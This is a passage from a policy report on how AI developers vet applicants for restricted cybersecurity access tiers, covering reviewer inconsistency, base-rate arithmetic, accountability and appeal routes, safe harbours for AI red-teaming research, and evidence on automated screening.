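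The two committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, and most of the papers they agreed on were ones both rejected. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected about half. This second figure is probably more relevant to an applicant with a good but not outstanding file.

Reviewers agreed even less about which papers raised ethical concerns. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other 22, but only three papers were on both lists. A security reviewer's search for the rare dangerous applicant is more like this task than like judging research quality. Reviewers disagreed partly because they were unsure what to flag, and clearer instructions could help.

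The choices also became more arbitrary as they became more selective. The two committees recommended 29 and 25 papers for special presentation and agreed on only three. Cortes and Lawrence add that reviewers' scores had no detectable relationship with later citations among the papers NeurIPS accepted in 2014, although scores did predict citations among rejected papers. Reviewers seem to have been reasonably good at recognising weak work and poor at ranking the rest. If the same is true of AI access, a company can trust its reviewers more to exclude clearly unsuitable applicants than to pick the best 50 organisations from thousands of plausible ones.

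Reviewers should disagree less often about applications for AI companies' basic access tiers than about NeurIPS papers, because those tiers rely mostly on identity checks. Judging a redacted test report or a "record of ethical operations" is closer to judging a research paper.

### Harsh reviewers and differing opinions

Cortes and Lawrence used the 2014 scores to find out where the disagreement came from. They treated each score as the sum of three parts:

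score = *f* + *b* + *e*

Here *f* is the quality that all reviewers see in the paper, *b* is how generous or harsh the reviewer is towards every paper, and *e* is the reviewer's own opinion of the paper. The variances, which measure how much each part differs from score to score, were 1.28 for *f*, 0.24 for *b* and 1.27 for *e*.

General harshness therefore accounted for less than a tenth of the variation, while individual opinion accounted for nearly half. If people who review requests for AI access disagree in the same way as academic reviewers, a manager who compared their approval rates would notice the harsh ones but could miss most of the disagreement.

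To find the rest, a company could copy NeurIPS and send some real applications to two reviewers without telling them which ones. If reviewers disagreed about a fifth of files, 400 duplicates would be enough to estimate the rate to within about four percentage points. The result would also help the company decide how large an audit for bias should be.

### When almost everyone is honest

The harm done by an inconsistent or mistaken review depends partly on how rare dangerous applicants are. In an invented example, 10,000 people apply to a programme and 50 of them mean harm. Reviewers catch 80% of those 50 and wrongly refuse 10% of everyone else.

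| | Refused | Admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Means harm | 40 | 10 |
| Legitimate | 995 | 8,955 |

The reviewers judge most legitimate applicants and most attackers correctly, but attackers are so rare that 995 of the 1,035 people refused, or 96%, are legitimate. The review still reduces the share of users who mean harm from one in 200 to about one in 900. But a company that counted every refusal as a prevented attack would greatly overstate how many it had prevented.

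The same totals could come from very different reviewers. Suppose half the files go to strict reviewers, who catch 96% of attackers and wrongly refuse 18% of honest applicants. The other half go to lenient reviewers, who catch 64% and wrongly refuse 2%. The overall rates are still 80% and 10%, so a manager who looked only at averages would miss the difference. But strict reviewers would make about nine in ten of the wrongful refusals, and lenient reviewers would let in nine of the ten attackers who got through. An attacker could improve their chances by reapplying until a lenient reviewer got the file.

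### What reapplying does to the odds

An attacker can exploit noise by reapplying, even without knowing which reviewers are lenient. In another invented case, an applicant who means harm has a 20% chance of passing each review and applies three times. If the reviews are independent, the chance that all three reviewers refuse is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, so the applicant has about a 49% chance of passing at least once. Anthropic allows a refused applicant to reapply after seven days, so three attempts need not take long.

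The 49% figure holds only if each result is a matter of luck. A 20% pass rate could also mean that one attacker in five has a forgery that would fool any reviewer and the rest have forgeries that would fool none. In that case, the share who got in would stay at 20% however many times they sent the same file. The more reviewers disagree about the same file, the closer the figure gets to 49%.

The NeurIPS results suggest roughly where a real review process falls between perfect consistency and pure luck. In 2021 each committee accepted about 23% of the duplicated papers, and at least one of the two accepted 34%. That second figure would have been 23% if the committees had always agreed, and about 40% if their decisions had been random. The second review therefore added roughly two thirds as many acceptances as it would have if decisions were random.

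Second attempts also help honest applicants, but only those who keep trying. Someone with a 10% chance of being wrongly refused each time has only a one in 1,000 chance of being wrongly refused three times in a row. If all 50 attackers in the invented programme applied up to three times and honest applicants gave up after one refusal, about 24 attackers would get in and 995 honest people would stay out. The closures of US disability offices suggest that honest applicants could realistically give up in this way, since the people most likely to give up were those who would have won on appeal.

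Keeping records should lower the 49%, because the later reviews would no longer be independent. A reviewer who could see the earlier application would know that a colleague had already caught a forged certificate, or that the applicant's employer had changed since last week. To start over, the attacker would need another identity document and perhaps another company. If records cut the chance of passing each of the second and third reviews from 20% to 5%, the chance of passing at least one of the three would fall from 49% to 28%.

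Records can also make an honest applicant's bad luck permanent, because a reviewer who sees that a colleague refused someone may assume the colleague had a good reason. As a compromise, reviewers could judge the new file before opening the old one, and change their decision only if they find a specific contradiction or a known forgery.

### Can reviewers learn to agree?

The strongest evidence on reducing inconsistency comes from restaurant inspectors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle. Inconsistency is common among officials who enforce complicated rules, as the law professor Daniel Ho documents in *Does peer review work?* (2017). One study of 40 American nuclear inspectors found that some detected under 10% of violations and others over 60%. Reformers often recommended peer review, in which colleagues assess each other's work, but the evidence for it was mainly case studies,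 so Ho tested it in a randomised trial with the King County inspectors.

For 16 weeks, a randomly chosen half of the county's food inspectors spent one day a week visiting restaurants with a randomly selected colleague. The two took turns conducting the inspection, but each scored the violations independently. They disagreed nearly 60% of the time, despite seeing the same kitchen. The participants discussed difficult rules at weekly meetings, and the department trained them on the violations that caused the most confusion.

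Ho reports that the inspectors in the trial detected 17 to 19% more violations on average. The increase came mostly from those who had been reluctant to cite restaurants, so the differences between inspectors shrank. Staff had feared that colleagues would criticise each other, but many found the visits useful. Three said they had learned from a colleague with 18 years' experience, who routinely asked delis to take their meat slicers apart because a slicer that looks spotless can be dirty inside.

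The county kept the practice, though only monthly or every two months. Substantial differences between inspectors remained, according to Ho and Elias (2019), in *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work*. (Elias managed the county's food programme during the trial.)

AI companies could run something similar by having pairs of reviewers score the same applications separately and then compare their reasons. A pair doing this one day a week would lose about a tenth of their weekly output, because they would get through half as many files that day. Companies should also track whether reviewers become stricter or more lenient. In Seattle the lenient inspectors became stricter, which is good if they had been missing real hazards. At an AI company, the same shift could mean refusing more honest people.

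Peer review may also work less well elsewhere. Ho and Ouellette (2020), in *Improving Scientific Judgments in Law and Government*, tested a form of it at the US patent office. Examiners cited more scientific literature and initially granted fewer applications, but the effects were much weaker and the costs much higher than Ho and Ouellette had expected from earlier research.

### Structured scoring

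Another approach is structured scoring, in which reviewers all answer the same questions and rate each part of a file against a written description before forming an overall view. For a redacted test report, the questions might be whether the client confirms the work, whether the client authorised the test beforehand, and whether the report shows the skills the tier requires. Two reviewers who disagree can then see which answers differ.

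A numerical scoring form isn't enough to make reviewers consistent, since NeurIPS reviewers already had one. The 2014 chairs also adjusted scores for harsh and generous reviewers, but they estimated that harshness caused little of the variation. Cortes and Lawrence recommend clearer criteria for the separate qualities of a paper, but warn against trying to remove personal judgement altogether. The Seattle inspectors agreed more often about violations closely linked to illness, which suggests that some questions are easier to answer consistently than others. A company could give those questions more weight if they also help tell honest applicants from dangerous ones.

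Writing good descriptions takes time, and reviewers have to spend longer on each file. Detailed scoring also risks penalising unusual evidence. A form that asks for the client's name has no obvious place for someone whose best work is 40 accepted bug reports under a pseudonym.

### Is a second reviewer worth the cost?

In double review, two people decide the same case, and the effect depends on what happens when they disagree. The table shows the results of four rules for the 10,000 invented applicants, assuming reviewers make mistakes independently.

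| Rule | Legitimate applicants refused | Harmful applicants admitted | Reviews needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 995 | 10 | 10,000 |
| A second reviewer checks refusals and can approve | About 100 | 18 | 11,035 |
| A second reviewer checks approvals and can refuse | About 1,890 | 2 | 18,965 |
| Two reviewers decide, with a third if they disagree | About 279 | 5 | 21,807 |

Checking refusals adds little work and lets in about 900 more honest people, but it also lets in eight more attackers. That might be a good trade for a tier limited to basic defensive work and a very bad one for a tier that covers attacks on power grids. Checking approvals has the opposite effects. Having a third reviewer settle disagreements reduces both kinds of mistake but more than doubles the work. At 20 minutes a file, the extra reviews would take about 3,900 hours, or roughly two people's work for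 a year. A large AI company could afford that, but an applicant already waiting more than two weeks might wait even longer.

In practice the gains would be smaller, because a forgery that fools one reviewer will often fool another, and smaller still if the second reviewer could see the first one's answer. In the US asylum offices, a supervisor reviewed every decision before the applicant received it, yet half the officers in one office were outliers. A supervisor who asks only whether a decision is defensible will let opposite decisions stand when both are defensible, as they were in the bug-bounty hunter's case. Reviewers should therefore record their own decisions before they see anyone else's.

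### Agreeing on the wrong answer

Reviewers can agree perfectly and still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that both accept papers based on the number of references. An AI company could be consistent in the same meaningless way if it approved every firm with more than 500 employees.

American immigration judges have recently become more alike in how they decide asylum claims. If two judges each deny 94%, the national denial rate in June 2026, they can disagree on at most 12% of the same claims. This agreement came partly from changes in who the judges were. TRAC counts 279 judges who were fired or resigned in fiscal years 2025 and 2026, or 38% of the bench at the end of 2024. The Trump administration removed judges with high grant rates, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Trump reshaped immigration court to crush asylum*. Officials also told newly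 hired judges to grant asylum only in rare circumstances, according to a Bloomberg Law report summarised by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project (2026).

An asylum seeker's result now depends less on which judge gets the file, but that doesn't make the decisions more accurate. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues anticipated part of this danger in 2007, when they rejected quotas for grants and recommended better training and more independent review. WashU's *Repairing the U.S. asylum system* reports that the immigration scholar Stephen Legomsky also cautioned against drastic responses to their findings.

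Some inconsistency among reviewers can protect people from a bad rule. Cortes and Lawrence argue that where mistakes are inevitable, variation may prevent reviewers from always rejecting the same kind of paper. If every reviewer at an AI company distrusted pseudonyms, the bug-bounty hunter could never get access, but if reviewers differed, she might get it on her second attempt.

But inconsistent reviewing is a poor remedy for a bad rule, because it also helps attackers, and it helps only those honest applicants who are lucky or persistent. A consistent mistake is also easier to find. If reviewers refused every pseudonymous researcher for the same recorded reason, a manager could see the pattern in the files and change the rule for all of them.

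## Who answers for a wrong refusal or a wrong approval?

A manager who notices that reviewers refuse every pseudonymous researcher can change the rule, but usually nobody outside the company can make her look for such patterns. Gatekeepers are accountable if they have a duty to explain their decisions to someone who can question them and impose consequences. Emailing a refusal without reasons doesn't meet that standard, and neither does offering a complaints form if complaints go to the team that made the decision and nobody can overrule that team.

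### Two mistakes on the same day

Suppose Anthropic refuses the bug-bounty hunter because the name on her passport doesn't match the name on her reports. It also approves a small testing firm, and one of its testers later uses Claude to hack a clinic and steal patients' records.

| | Honest researcher refused | Approved tester attacks a clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows? | She does. Anthropic knows that it refused her, but not that she was honest | The clinic, once it notices, and Anthropic, if its monitoring catches the requests |
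| Who can complain? | She can | The clinic, its patients, the police, regulators and politicians |
| Who can reverse the decision? | Anthropic | Anthropic can withdraw access, but nobody can undo the theft |
| Who pays? | She loses income, and the flaws she would have found stay open | The clinic and its patients, the tester if caught, and Anthropic in reputation and perhaps in court |

Access terms often leave liability unresolved, as Lavinda found with academic programmes, so it may be unclear who has to compensate the clinic. The SAFE AI Act might not settle the question either, because it would cover models' unintended actions, and the model gave this tester what he asked for.

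The tester is easier to hold to account than the reviewer who refused the researcher. Toh and Jain want identity checks, logging and revocable access for the most capable systems, so that developers can trace each use to somebody responsible. Anthropic could use its logs to identify the tester who attacked the clinic. A record of who refused the researcher and why would be just as easy to keep, but Anthropic doesn't promise her one in its instructions.

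### Why refusing is safer for the reviewer

If a wrong approval does 99 times as much harm as a wrong refusal, a reviewer trying to minimise total harm should approve anyone whose chance of being malicious is below one in 100. At one in 100, the expected harm of approving (0.01 × 99) equals the expected harm of refusing (0.99 × 1).

If she hears about nine in ten of her wrong approvals but only one in ten of her wrong refusals, and learns from what she hears, her threshold falls to about one in 900. In the previous section's invented programme, one applicant in 200 meant harm, so her first threshold would admit an average applicant and her new one would refuse them. She has become stricter without being told to, because she is responding sensibly to the mistakes she hears about.

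Refusals become visible when they affect many well-known organisations at once. More than a hundred executives protested when the June directive took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, but a freelancer refused by email can't organise a protest like that. Companies also lose revenue when they turn customers away, which pushes them towards approval, but they lose much more by refusing a bank than a freelancer. So the extra caution probably falls mostly on small applicants.

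A company could correct some of this by having a separate team recheck a random sample of refusals each month. The managers who hear about attacks would then also hear how many honest people their reviewers had turned away.

### What company rules offer

A refused applicant who wants to reapply to Anthropic can download her first application, so she has a record of what the reviewer saw. But Anthropic doesn't promise to give reasons for a refusal. Reapplying works well if she realises she left out a document, but if the reviewer misjudged a complete file, she has to guess what to change.

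People already in the programme have a better way to contest a block. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026) is an approval letter that its recipient posted online. It dates from September, before the three tiers existed, and tells him what to do if the safeguards still block legitimate work. He should check that he is using the approved account and that the task isn't prohibited, then send the details through a form for reporting false positives. Anthropic's staff then review the specific block.

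Someone at Anthropic will review an approved user's wrongly blocked request, while a wrongly refused applicant has to start a new application. This may be partly because approved users are fewer and Anthropic already knows who they are. Neither route lets an outsider overrule the company. The letter also limits the approval to the uses the applicant described, so he could lose access if his work moves beyond them.

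### European rights against automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lets people object to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract requires it, if the person explicitly consents or if another law authorises it. In the first two cases, the company must at least let the person reach a human, give their side and contest the decision.

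If the bug-bounty hunter lived in Germany and software alone refused her, she would have a reasonable argument under the article. She earns her living from this work, and the regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a significant effect. But the article wouldn't help her if a reviewer had really considered her file. It protects only individuals, so a testing firm couldn't use it. If she won, she would get a human decision, which could be another refusal.

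Article 22 may still apply to a company's decisions even if an employee clicks the final button. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates credit scores. SCHUFA argued that it only produced a score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score automatically is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, Article 22 could apply to an identity-checking company that scores applicants for AI access, if the developer's reviewers nearly always follow the score. No court seems to have ruled on AI access yet.

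Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, has stronger complaint rules. An online platform that suspends a user for breaking its terms has to give reasons and accept complaints for six months. It can't leave those complaints entirely to software. The user can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, whose decisions aren't binding.

These rules probably don't cover most AI access decisions. The law defines an online platform as a service that stores users' information and spreads it to the public at their request, whereas Claude answers the person who asked. The rules also deal with penalties for content or conduct, and Anthropic wouldn't be penalising the researcher by declining to loosen her safeguards. A user who was expelled would have a somewhat better case.

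### Why American administrative law rarely helps

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a US federal agency that denies a written application must normally give prompt notice and briefly state its grounds, and a court can set aside an arbitrary decision. Someone refused access to an AI model would want roughly these protections, but the Act defines an agency as an authority of the US government, so it doesn't bind Anthropic or OpenAI.

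A private company can't legally refuse to contract with someone because of their race. An applicant who suspects this has to prove that race made the difference, which is very hard without knowing the company's reasons or how it treated other applicants.

Even when the government makes the decision, the Act doesn't help much if officials use export controls. Section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts export-control work from most of the Act, including the duty to explain a denial and the provisions on court review. The exceptions concern penalties. A Canadian hospital that lost access to Fable 5 in June therefore couldn't have used the Act to demand reasons from the Commerce Department or to ask a judge whether the directive was arbitrary.

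Courts can still hear some claims. In 1992 a federal appeals court held that a similar exemption in an earlier export law didn't block constitutional claims or claims that officials had exceeded their legal powers. Anthropic could have argued that remote use of a model isn't an export. The hospital would have had more trouble, since foreign organisations outside the United States have few constitutional rights. Commerce also has an internal appeal to an under secretary, but in June he would have been reviewing a decision by his own superior, the Commerce Secretary.

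An organisation left off the White House's list of trusted partners would struggle to challenge that decision in court. Courts generally review an agency's final action, which is hard to identify when developers and officials choose partners together under a voluntary framework with no single office in charge.

*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) suggests settling more of this in advance. Governments of countries that produce frontier models would define in law which uses need state oversight, and set up institutions to police them. Developers would keep access open for allied countries' cybersecurity agencies, incident responders and operators of critical infrastructure, even when a government restricts everyone else. This would probably help the Canadian hospital more than an appeal would, because a defender can't wait months for a court while attackers exploit a flaw.

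### Published criteria and secret checks

People can't easily challenge a decision without knowing the criteria behind it. In her commentary for RUSI, Louise Marie Hurel asks who sets the access tiers, on what published criteria, and what recourse people have if they are excluded. She thinks tiers can be reasonable, but objects that each developer invents its own while the US government uses a classified threshold. She argues that "trusted partner" can work as a political label because it doesn't describe what a partner may do with a model.

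Hurel admits that standards bodies are slow, so she proposes a staged approach. Developers and governments would first agree on a shared vocabulary and some minimum disclosures, including what triggers a review and what a trusted partner has to show. Formal standards would come later. Even rules for classified programmes could follow a common framework that governments publish at least in part. She also wants to apply established information security principles, such as giving people only the access a task needs and only for as long as the task needs it. For example, she asks whether a government review needs 30 days or 30 was just the number people could agree on.

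Developers could benefit too. A company that negotiates with a government alone has little to cite when officials make an unreasonable demand. Hurel argues that a shared standard would make such demands easier to resist.

There are good security reasons to keep some things secret. If reviewers recognise forged test reports by a pattern in the files, publishing the pattern would show forgers what to remove. Publishing a precise capability threshold might reveal what worries the NSA. If officials refused a firm because an informant had described its hidden owners, explaining the refusal could expose the informant.

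These reasons apply much more strongly to methods of detection and intelligence than to entry conditions. Anthropic already publishes which credentials it accepts. A forger gains little from knowing that CREST accreditation counts, because a reviewer can verify a claim with CREST.

Courts have also found ways to examine secrets without publishing them. In a 2025 case about credit checks, the EU's Court of Justice held that people are entitled to an explanation of how an automated decision used their data. A company that claims trade secrecy has to give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. In some British immigration appeals, security-cleared lawyers see evidence withheld from the appellant and argue on the appellant's behalf.

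An AI company could combine these ideas by giving a refused applicant a general reason, such as that it couldn't confirm who owns her company, and letting an independent reviewer see the rest. An honest applicant could then send better evidence, while a criminal would learn only slightly more than from the refusal alone.

### Researchers who look for faults in the models

Gatekeepers have a conflict of interest when applicants want to test the company's products, because a researcher might find that a model's safeguards are weak and publish the result. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) warned that companies could favour researchers who share their values. It reported a strong impression among researchers that knowing employees at OpenAI made it easier to get into its programmes. Applicants without connections sometimes got no reply.

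This evidence came from informal discussions among the paper's authors and their colleagues, and they acknowledged that the sample was skewed. They also couldn't tell how much of the silence was due to favouritism, since companies had large backlogs and few staff to deal with them.

Longpre and colleagues reported that companies' terms forbade many of the methods researchers use to find faults, such as getting around a model's safeguards. Midjourney, an image generator company, repeatedly suspended an artist without warning or justification after he investigated whether its images copied existing work. The researchers examined the policies of seven developers and found evidence of an appeals process at only three.

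"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposed that companies make two voluntary commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. The company could not decide alone what counts as good faith. Under a technical safe harbour, it would promise not to suspend their accounts for such work.

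A company could keep the technical promise by letting universities or non-profits approve researchers. Each university would have its own traceable access key and answer for any misuse. A company that didn't want to share the decision could publish its selection criteria, reply by a deadline, give reasons and offer an appeal, preferably with independent reviewers.

A safe harbour protects people based on what they did, so anyone who stole data or kept a flaw secret for profit would lose the protection, even if they claimed to be a researcher. This reasoning works for tests of models that the public can already use, but less well for restricted hacking models, where discovering a user's dishonesty afterwards may be too late. Letting universities decide also creates new gatekeepers. Longpre and colleagues recognise that a company could undermine the idea by choosing only a few partners or excluding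 its critics.

The proposal had some early effect. After reading a draft, OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour to academic research on model safety, although the scope remained somewhat ambiguous. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) then made the case to US policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes similar protections. The code is voluntary and dates from July 2025, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Under the section reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories agree to give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe. They also agree to publish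 criteria for assessing evaluators' applications and not to retaliate against those who follow the rules. They can't normally delay publication of a finding by more than 30 working days. This goes some way towards what Hurel wants, but it covers only people who evaluate a model's risks, not a hospital that wants to use the model for defence.

In January 2026 the bug-bounty platform HackerOne launched a standard safe harbour for AI research that companies can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). CyberScoop reports that it builds on a 2022 US Justice Department policy against prosecuting good-faith security research. Under HackerOne's older safe harbour for security work, people who disagree about whether research was in good faith should look to common practice in the field. That is fairer than leaving the decision to the company's discretion, but someone still has to interpret common practice.

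### A committee for unapproved drugs

Drug companies face a similar problem when dying patients ask for a medicine that regulators haven't approved. Companies can provide the drug outside a clinical trial, which is called compassionate use. They can also refuse without justifying the decision, as *An analysis of common ethical justifications for compassionate use programs* points out.

In 2015 Janssen, part of Johnson & Johnson, tried sharing these decisions. It had a promising drug for multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, and expected more requests than it could meet. The company approached Arthur Caplan, an ethicist at New York University (NYU) who had worked on allocating donated organs, according to NYU Langone Health's *Section of Medical Ethics Compassionate Use Advisory Committee*. NYU chose and managed an international committee of doctors, ethicists and patient representatives.

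A patient's doctor sent Janssen a standard form. Janssen's doctors screened out patients for whom the drug seemed too risky and those who could still join a trial or try an approved treatment. The committee's staff then made sure names, gender and nationality were hidden. Each week a doctor, an ethicist and a patient representative from the committee voted. Members didn't learn who would vote until the day before, which made lobbying difficult. The committee aimed to answer within five working days, and it decided six emergency requests within one.

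Members knew about the Seattle dialysis committee and refused to consider patients' jobs, incomes or marriages. They asked whether anyone depended entirely on the patient, but used the answer only to break ties when the drug was scarce.

*A Pilot Experiment in Responding to Individual Patient Requests for Compassionate Use* (Caplan, Bateman-House and Waldstreicher, 2019) covers the first 19 months, and Johnson & Johnson's *The Compassionate Use Advisory Committee* summarises the figures. Janssen considered 324 requests and screened out 144. The committee recommended approving 163 of the remaining 180. Janssen approved all 163, and two more after the patients' doctors sent further medical information.

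Janssen kept the legal power to decide, but it had agreed to explain any departure from the committee's advice. This let outsiders question the company, although they couldn't penalise it. The committee would reconsider a patient's request only if there were new facts, such as recent laboratory results. Patients who thought it had weighed the original facts badly could not appeal. The committee reconsidered 20 requests because of new facts and approved 16.

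Janssen's doctors screened out most of the unsuccessful requests before they reached the committee. Many of those patients had other options, but the doctors excluded 62 because the drug's risks seemed too great or were unknown, which can be difficult to judge. An AI company could likewise set up an impressive committee and still make most of the refusals itself.

The people involved considered the pilot a success, and NYU Langone Health's *Division of Medical Ethics Compassionate Use Advisory Committees* reports that an outside party agreed. But the shortage lasted only a few months, so the committee rarely had to choose between patients. Janssen couldn't tell the committee how patients fared, only whether their doctors asked for more of the drug. A few doctors sent most of the requests, and the committee couldn't help patients whose doctors never asked.

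For AI access, a committee like this would suit appeals better than first decisions. In the previous section's invented programme, reviewers refused 1,035 of 10,000 applicants. If a fifth of the refused applicants appealed, the committee would get 207 cases, not many more than the 180 NYU's committee handled. It could include a security specialist, someone who works with small firms or independent researchers, and an ethicist, with names hidden where possible.

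The comparison has an important limit, because the patients' doctors had little reason to deceive anyone and a mistaken approval mainly endangered the patient. A committee reviewing AI access would need to see fraud checks and perhaps intelligence, and it should sometimes uphold a refusal that the applicant can't fully understand. It should also see cases where approved users did harm, because if it heard only from refused applicants, it would learn only about wrong refusals and might become too lenient.

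### Using an open-weight model instead

A refused applicant can also download an open-weight model instead. The bug-bounty hunter could run one on her own computer under any name she liked, and no company could suspend her. In 2024, many safety researchers tested Meta's Llama models because they could do so without risking suspension. Having the weights also lets researchers study a model's internal workings, which closed systems rarely allow.

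An open model may be good enough for checking whether a suspected flaw is real, but closed models were still better at the hardest exploitation work in mid-2026. Hurel also stresses in her RUSI commentary that a skilled user with good tools can make up some of the difference, though she doubts the evidence for the common claim that open models are only months behind. The largest open models also need expensive hardware, so a freelancer might have to rent it from a cloud company, which could have its own rules about hacking.

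Safety researchers can be wrong to study an open model. A fault in Llama doesn't show that ChatGPT, which has far more users, has the same fault. Open models can also come with legal conditions. Llama 2's licence ended a user's rights if they used the model's output in certain intellectual property lawsuits, even though Meta couldn't delete their copy.

Countries can make the same choice as individuals. Hurel notes that Singapore's national AI programme builds on Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and she expects more governments to look for alternatives if US officials keep restricting American models.

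Open-weight models don't make gatekeepers more accountable and may make them less so. Someone who is refused access but finds a tolerable open-weight substitute has less reason to complain. The company then doesn't learn that it refused an honest person, and it can no longer monitor her work.

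## Does automating the first decision reduce bias and inconsistency?

Automated intake, meaning software that makes or prepares the first decision on an applicant or a request, can remove the inconsistency found among human reviewers, because a program that applies a fixed rule gives the same file the same answer every time. Whether it also removes bias depends on the rule. Dutch officials once gave women students smaller grants because women were supposed to be able to sew their own clothes, as Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) recount in *Automated Discretion*. Automating the decision would have ended this practice if the program ignored the student's sex, but would have applied it to every woman student in the country if the program contained the officials' rule.

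Software can check an applicant against fixed conditions, compare a face with a passport, or predict from past cases how someone will behave. The next section covers language models, which can also read a test report. OpenAI wants to automate more of its access decisions over time. AI companies don't seem to have published any comparison of software with their own reviewers, so the evidence below comes from courts, hiring and welfare.

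### Where software chose better than people

American judges decide millions of times a year whether to jail a defendant before trial. The decision depends mainly on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released, so it is a good test of statistical software. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) describes a program trained on past cases and a simulation of the effect of following its predictions. Crime could have fallen by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or the number jailed could have fallen by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Racial disparities could have shrunk at the same time.

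Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk prediction in criminal courts, that "crime" here mostly meant failing to turn up in court. They also report that the judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% nearly as often as those with a risk of 48%. The judges were too lenient with high-risk defendants facing minor charges and too harsh with low-risk defendants facing serious ones. Stricter judges jailed more people at every level of risk, rather than starting with the riskiest. If reviewers at AI companies behave similarly, telling them to be stricter may lead them to refuse more people at every level of risk, with little extra protection from attackers.

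Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a program to imitate the judges, and it reduced crime more than the judges did. Such a program probably captures what judges usually do with each kind of case and leaves out much of what varies from day to day. It would also copy any prejudice that most of the judges shared.

The best evidence from hiring is *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2017), which covers 15 firms that recruited for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Turnover was the firms' main worry, since the median recruit left after 99 days, several weeks of which were paid training. The firms gradually introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, and recruits then stayed about 25% longer.

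Managers could still overrule the test, for example by hiring a yellow applicant while a green one was available. On average they made about a fifth of the exceptions they could have. Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, the opposite of what we would expect if they were using good private information. A manager whose rate of exceptions was one standard deviation higher (a fairly typical difference between two managers) had recruits who stayed about 6% less time. At the firms that measured output, these recruits weren't noticeably more productive either.

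Hoffman and colleagues didn't assign discretion at random. They also had no data on job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have been cases where a green-rated applicant declined one. Security testing is skilled work, and they warn that a manager's judgement may be more valuable when hiring for such work.

### Nobody sees how refused applicants would have behaved

Missing outcomes complicate any comparison between software and people. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, gives an example from a small-loans company he advised as a student. When a loan officer had approved a borrower whom the software would have refused, he could look up whether the borrower repaid. But when the officer had refused someone whom the software would have approved, there was no loan, so he couldn't check whether the software was right.

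It isn't safe to assume that refused people would have behaved like approved people with the same record. The officer may have noticed something that wasn't in the file.

Researchers have found several ways around this. Kleinberg and colleagues used the fact that courts assigned cases to judges roughly at random. If one judge releases 70% of defendants and another releases 90% of a similar group, researchers can use the second judge's extra releases to see how people the first judge would have jailed behave when released. Even the most lenient judges jailed some defendants, so the researchers had to try different assumptions about how those defendants would have behaved.

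Hoffman and colleagues compared applicants whom managers had passed over but hired in a later month with the people chosen first. Green applicants passed over for a yellow one stayed about 4% longer than that person, though this estimate is imprecise. Greens and yellows passed over for a red applicant stayed 14% and 12% longer, respectively. This comparison tests the managers' exceptions directly, but it covers only people who were still available and whom the firm wanted later.

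*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial that avoided much of the problem. A court in Dane County, Wisconsin, showed its judge a risk score and a recommendation in some cases but not in others. An invented example shows why this helps. Suppose 1,000 defendants go before a judge with the score and 1,000 before a judge without it, and 800 in each group are released. Of those released, 80 in the first group and 100 in the second commit a crime. Chance should have put about the same number of would-be offenders in each group, so the judge with the score must have detained about 20 more of them. Because both judges detained 200 people, the judge with the score also detained about 20 fewer harmless people. That judge therefore made about 40 fewer mistakes, even though nobody knows the total number of mistakes in either group.

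In the real trial, the score made no detectable difference to the number of mistakes. The software never made decisions alone, so the researchers could only calculate the best and worst results it might have had. Even so, they found that the recommendations alone would have been worse than the judge's decisions at predicting missed court dates and violent crime, mostly because the recommendations were too harsh.

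This study and the earlier bail study tested different software, which may be why their results seem to conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues built a machine-learning model for research, while the Wisconsin court used a simple points system, based on age and criminal history, that courts use in practice. A company that buys a scoring product can't assume it will perform as well as the best one in the literature.

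### Why misuse of AI is harder to predict than crime

About 30% of the 1,891 defendants in the Wisconsin trial had the main outcomes it measured, which gave the researchers more than 500 cases. In the invented AI programme from the section on inconsistency, reviewers admitted nearly 9,000 of 10,000 applicants, including ten of the 50 who meant harm. At that rate, a company would need about half a million users to record as many cases of misuse.

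It also wouldn't recognise all of them. Courts miss crimes that nobody reports, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out, but they do record missed court dates. A user who asks Claude for an exploit may use it weeks later on a computer that Anthropic can't see, and the victim may never learn which tool the attacker had. If the company traced half of the ten attackers, it would have five examples of attackers to learn from, and its records would wrongly show the other five as harmless users.

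If the company instead trained a program on its reviewers' 1,035 past refusals, the program would learn to predict whom reviewers refuse rather than who is dangerous, because 995 of the people they refused were honest.

High accuracy means little here, because a program that approved all 10,000 applicants would be right in 99.5% of cases. A better measure is how often a program gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen offender than to a randomly chosen non-offender. A coin toss would score 50%. One review found results between 64% and 73% for six risk tools used before trial. Suppose a program for screening AI applicants reached 70%, and the scores in each group followed a bell curve of the same width. To catch 40 of the 50 attackers, the company would have to refuse about 54% of honest applicants, or more than 5,000 people.

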